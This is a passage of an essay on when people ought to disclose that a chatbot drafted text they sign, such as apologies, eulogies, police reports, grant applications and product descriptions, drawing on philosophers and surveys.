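A better answer deals with the parents who *would* act differently if they knew a machine wrote the text. Some readers would trust a column less if they knew the writer's religion or sex, but that doesn't mean a health director must print either. Readers' preference for knowing a fact creates a duty to disclose it only if the fact bears on what they are using the text for. If somebody has checked the clinic's opening hours, they are no less accurate because a chatbot typed them, and distrusting them for that reason is a prejudice. A letter of sympathy is different, because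 it seems to show the sender's own attention.

Fang and colleagues found that disclosure matters more when the writer couldn't have managed without AI. Their finding gives this view some support, because that is when a text is most misleading about its writer's ability. The product survey also found that 40% of respondents didn't think disclosure was necessary, a much larger share than among news readers, although the two surveys asked different questions.

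The rule still has a practical weakness, because somebody has to decide which reliance is reasonable. Usually it will be the writer, who has an interest in concluding that the reader is prejudiced. The rule therefore works best when a court, journal or funder applies it in advance to a whole class of texts. A writer deciding alone can at least imagine the reader finding out later that a machine wrote the text, and ask whether they could honestly explain why nothing the reader relied on was false.

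### Some texts people should write themselves

In *I'm begging you*, the *New York Times* columnist Bret Stephens (2026) asks people not to use AI to help them write at all, whether or not they label the result. The Effective Altruism Forum post is almost as strict, and objects even when someone gives the AI detailed notes and edits what it produces. Its writer considers writing an essential part of thinking, and finds AI prose vague and wrong in ways that are hard to notice. For scholars, Inframethodology's *Why Scholars and Students Should Write Their Own Sentences and Paragraphs* adds that signing a chatbot's version of your own ideas "feels fraudulent", even when the version is accurate.

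If people lose some of their own thinking when they adopt machine-written text, disclosure does not restore it. The evidence for that loss is suggestive but doesn't support a total ban. Mirończuk describes an experiment on creative problem solving by Wong and Qiu (2026). People who used ChatGPT freely did better while they had it, but kept no advantage once they worked alone. Those who came up with their own ideas first and then used ChatGPT to develop them did best on the later task without it, which is a reason to think before prompting.

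Battisti (2025), in *Second-Person Authenticity and the Mediating Role of AI*, gives a different reason, about what people owe each other. Battisti imagines a couple, Jamie and Kia, quarrelling by text message. Jamie pastes Kia's messages into ChatGPT, reviews the replies it drafts and sends them. The replies express what Jamie means better than Jamie could have, and the couple make peace.

Battisti thinks that Jamie has nevertheless done something wrong, but finds the obvious explanations inadequate. Secrecy can't fully explain the wrong, because Kia might still be unhappy if Jamie had admitted to using ChatGPT. Laziness can't explain it either, since some people settle quarrels effortlessly without wronging anyone. And Jamie isn't necessarily indifferent to Kia, because someone who knows they argue badly may turn to a chatbot out of concern for the relationship.

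In Battisti's own explanation, a partner who has promised to mow the lawn but does it badly can pay a gardener, and everyone is better off. But a partner who is bad at consoling people can't pay a psychologist to comfort their bereaved partner instead, however skilled the psychologist. Only the result matters with the lawn, while the value of consolation depends on who gives it. Battisti thinks apologies are like consolation. The person apologising has to go through the thinking and feeling that produce the words, and the words have to fit the person their partner knows. If ChatGPT had learned to imitate Jamie perfectly from old messages, the apology would fit Jamie, but Jamie still wouldn't have done the thinking and feeling behind it.

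Battisti answers the objection that people often ask friends what to say to their partners by distinguishing between kinds of help. Battisti considers it harmless for a friend to ask questions until Jamie understands the quarrel, or for Jamie to use a chatbot in the same way. A friend who dictates the apology causes the same problem as ChatGPT, but less often, because friends are sometimes busy or refuse. Battisti also permits help with grammar and translation.

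In *AI, Authenticity, and the Chatbot between Us*, Lavazza (2025) shares some of these worries but thinks AI can improve an apology morally as well as stylistically. In Lavazza's version of the story, Jamie refines the prompt several times and edits the result, so the message is a joint work. Jamie may find words for something they couldn't express before. Lavazza also appeals to Kant, for whom an act has moral worth when a person does it out of duty, whether or not it comes naturally.

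Battisti (2025), in *Co-authoring Apologies with ChatGPT Can Support Relationships but not Second-Person Authenticity*, answers that Kia can't tell which parts of a joint message are Jamie's, so she can't judge whether their bond is intact. As for Kant, an arrogant person who hates apologising can still do it authentically, but has to bear the burden in person. Nobody has a duty to apologise better than they can. Battisti concedes that Kia might suspend judgment and see whether Jamie learns to apologise.

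The reply about joint messages is much stronger if Jamie keeps the conversation with ChatGPT secret. If Jamie showed Kia the whole conversation, including the drafts Jamie rejected as too smooth or untrue, Kia might learn more about Jamie's feelings than she would from three lines Jamie wrote without help. Disclosure seems to matter more here than Battisti allows.

Disclosure can also make things worse. In February 2023, an office at Vanderbilt University's Peabody College emailed students about a mass shooting at Michigan State University, with a line at the foot crediting ChatGPT. Students objected, and the office apologised. Writing for the Prindle Institute (2023), one critic questioned what the office had to apologise for. The message wasn't insincere or badly worded, and universities normally have a staff member draft such letters for someone else to approve. The critic argues that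 the lack of a human author isn't the main concern in cases like this. That is convincing for institutional letters, since few students imagine a dean writing them with deep emotion, but a message from a friend is different.

Writers themselves are divided. PsyPost's *Psychology shows why using AI for Valentine's Day could be disastrous* reports five experiments in which people imagined using AI for love letters, birthday cards and similar messages, and felt guiltier than if they had written the messages themselves. But *Supporting Without Taking Over* (2026) found that only 8% of people who wrote about gratitude with real AI tools raised worries about authenticity. The share was 10% when the AI wrote alongside them and 5% when it guided them. One participant found the suggested text "more fake and inauthentic", but more participants complained about poor or repetitive suggestions. On Battisti's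 account the recipient's judgment counts, so neither result settles much about the writer's duty to disclose.

Battisti wrote about couples, and thinks the argument might extend to friends, relatives and spiritual leaders but hardly to a postal clerk, so it doesn't automatically cover the other texts that people want to protect. A congregation may assume that a sermon comes from the preacher's own reflection. But the Church of England once had clergy without a licence to preach read sermons from an official printed book, and nobody was deceived, because what the congregation expects matters more than whether the text is a sermon.

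The case for a continuing duty is stronger in peer review, because an editor chooses a reviewer for that person's judgment. Kaebnick and colleagues said that reviewers shouldn't rely solely on AI, partly to preserve a community of scholars who answer one another. In a *Nature* survey of 5,229 academics, which Mirończuk summarises, more than 60% rejected having AI write the first report on a paper, though 57% accepted its help with, for example, questions about the manuscript. *JAMA* applies the same reasoning to authors by barring AI-drafted opinion pieces. That reasoning seems sound where readers want one person's judgment but excessive where they want information, and a newspaper's opinion page offers both.

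### What the signer understands

Mirończuk cares more about whether the signer can defend the claims than about any declaration. His test is to ask them to reconstruct the reasoning, including why they used a particular method or source and what else they considered.

He applies the test claim by claim. The philosopher Neil Levy has argued that in large scientific collaborations often nobody can answer for the whole paper, so it would be odd to demand more of someone who worked with a chatbot. Each contributor should be able to defend the claims in their own part, and having the final say isn't enough. Mirończuk contrasts research with Luciano Floridi's account of "distant writing", in which a person designs a literary work, selects from what the model produces and answers for the result. Unlike a scientist, a novelist can do that without being able to defend any factual claim.

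Mirończuk thinks authors should still disclose when AI produced data, wrote analysis code or altered a procedure. But where an institution wants a declaration about responsibility, he would have authors confirm that they followed sound practices rather than list their tools. He admits that an author who would lie about using a chatbot could lie about this too. Supervisors and examiners can also question authors in person without letting them use AI, although nobody has yet tested how well or how fairly this works.

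This gives people who think a signature is enough a standard for when one is worth having. A director who could explain what the column leaves out, and why, has vouched for it in a way that one who merely found it plausible has not. The standard doesn't address the concern of a mourner or the recipient of an apology, who wasn't looking for somebody to defend a claim.

### Five cases

The table shows what each view implies where no law or contract decides the matter. To make the differences easier to see, the same thing happens in every case: someone asks a chatbot for a draft, reads it, checks the facts, and signs it or reads it aloud as their own. For the view that people should write some texts themselves, the table follows Battisti's reasoning, because Stephens would rule out all five cases.

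| Text | A signature is enough | Readers are entitled to know | It depends on reliance | Some texts can't be delegated | Where they agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health column | No notice | Notice | No notice if the director has judged the advice as a whole | AI may draft it | Three accept a thoroughly checked column without a notice |
| Police report | No notice | Notice | Notice | The officer should write the account | Three think the signature falls short |
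| Eulogy | No notice | Notice | Notice, unless mourners expect a hired writer | The speaker should write it | Three think adoption falls short |
| Grant application | No notice | Notice | Notice if AI shaped the plan | The applicant should devise the plan; AI may help with the language | Three object to hidden AI help with the plan |
| Product description | No notice | Notice | No notice | AI may draft it | Three accept it without a notice |

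Whether the director should still disclose that a machine wrote the health column depends on what the director checked. Checking the vaccination figures supplied only part of the judgment that parents rely on. The director could supply the rest by going through the whole column, asking what was missing and adding a warning for children who shouldn't have the vaccine. That would take another half-hour and help parents more than a notice would.

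A police report is harder to fix by checking, because its value depends on its being one witness's memory, and an officer who reads a fluent draft first may come to remember what the draft describes. The officer could then sign in good faith even if the draft is wrong. Questioning in court is a limited safeguard, since many cases never get that far and a lawyer who doesn't know about the draft won't ask about it. California's rule that a signed report must still carry a notice is therefore easier to justify than a similar rule for columns would be. Battisti never discusses police work, but the test of who performs the task fits testimony at least as well as it fits an apology. An officer could meet it by writing down what they remember before any software produces a narrative.

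Almost nobody has a good word for an AI-drafted **eulogy**. One Foot Tsunami's *Don't Let A.I. Write a Eulogy* (2026) quotes Dan Brooks, whose friend sat through a eulogy that he became convinced was AI-written, and felt he had heard "a computer save a man from thinking about his dead friend". Blashki (2026), in *Don't let AI give your eulogy*, had a similar reaction to a retirement speech that was beautifully written and "utterly lifeless". (Neither could be certain, and people do write lifeless speeches unaided.)

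Muir, in *The rise of the robot eulogisers*, defends using chatbots to write eulogies. Many people can't write well, especially in the week of a funeral, and a chatbot that arranges a family's memories into a story takes one task off them. If the memories are the speaker's own, the mourners still get most of what they came for. A notice is a poor remedy whether or not the memories are the speaker's own, because few people want a speaker to interrupt a funeral to credit the software. A grieving son would do better to have the chatbot ask him questions about his father, and then write down his own answers.

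A funder can settle the question for grant applications by asking for disclosure, as Brazil's national research council does. Where a funder hasn't asked, undisclosed chatbot use can make a clear proposal weaker evidence that the applicant is strong. Suppose that 80% of strong applicants and 20% of weak ones would write a clear proposal on their own. A panel that starts with even odds and then reads a clear proposal should think it 80% likely that the applicant is strong. If half of the applicants in each group who would have written a muddled proposal get a chatbot to fix it, 90% of strong applicants and 60% of weak ones submit clear proposals, and the likelihood falls from 80% to 60%.

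If everyone who used the chatbot admits it, the panel can trust the remaining clear proposals as before. But a clear proposal with a disclosure note comes from one in ten strong applicants and four in ten weak ones, so the panel should estimate only a 20% chance that its writer is strong. Penalizing disclosure is then rational. The penalty shrinks if strong applicants also use chatbots to save time. It is a mistake if the applicant's own draft was unclear because they were writing in a second language, since the panel is supposed to fund good research, not good English. That is a reason to ask applicants whether AI shaped the plan, but not whether it polished the writing.

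A product description needs the least disclosure. Someone buying boots wants to know whether they are waterproof, and the shop is responsible for that claim whoever wrote it. The 60% who wanted disclosure even here would learn nothing about the boots from it. A line such as "I've worn these through two winters" is different because the buyer takes it as somebody's experience. If nobody at the shop has worn them, the line is false even with a notice that a chatbot wrote it.
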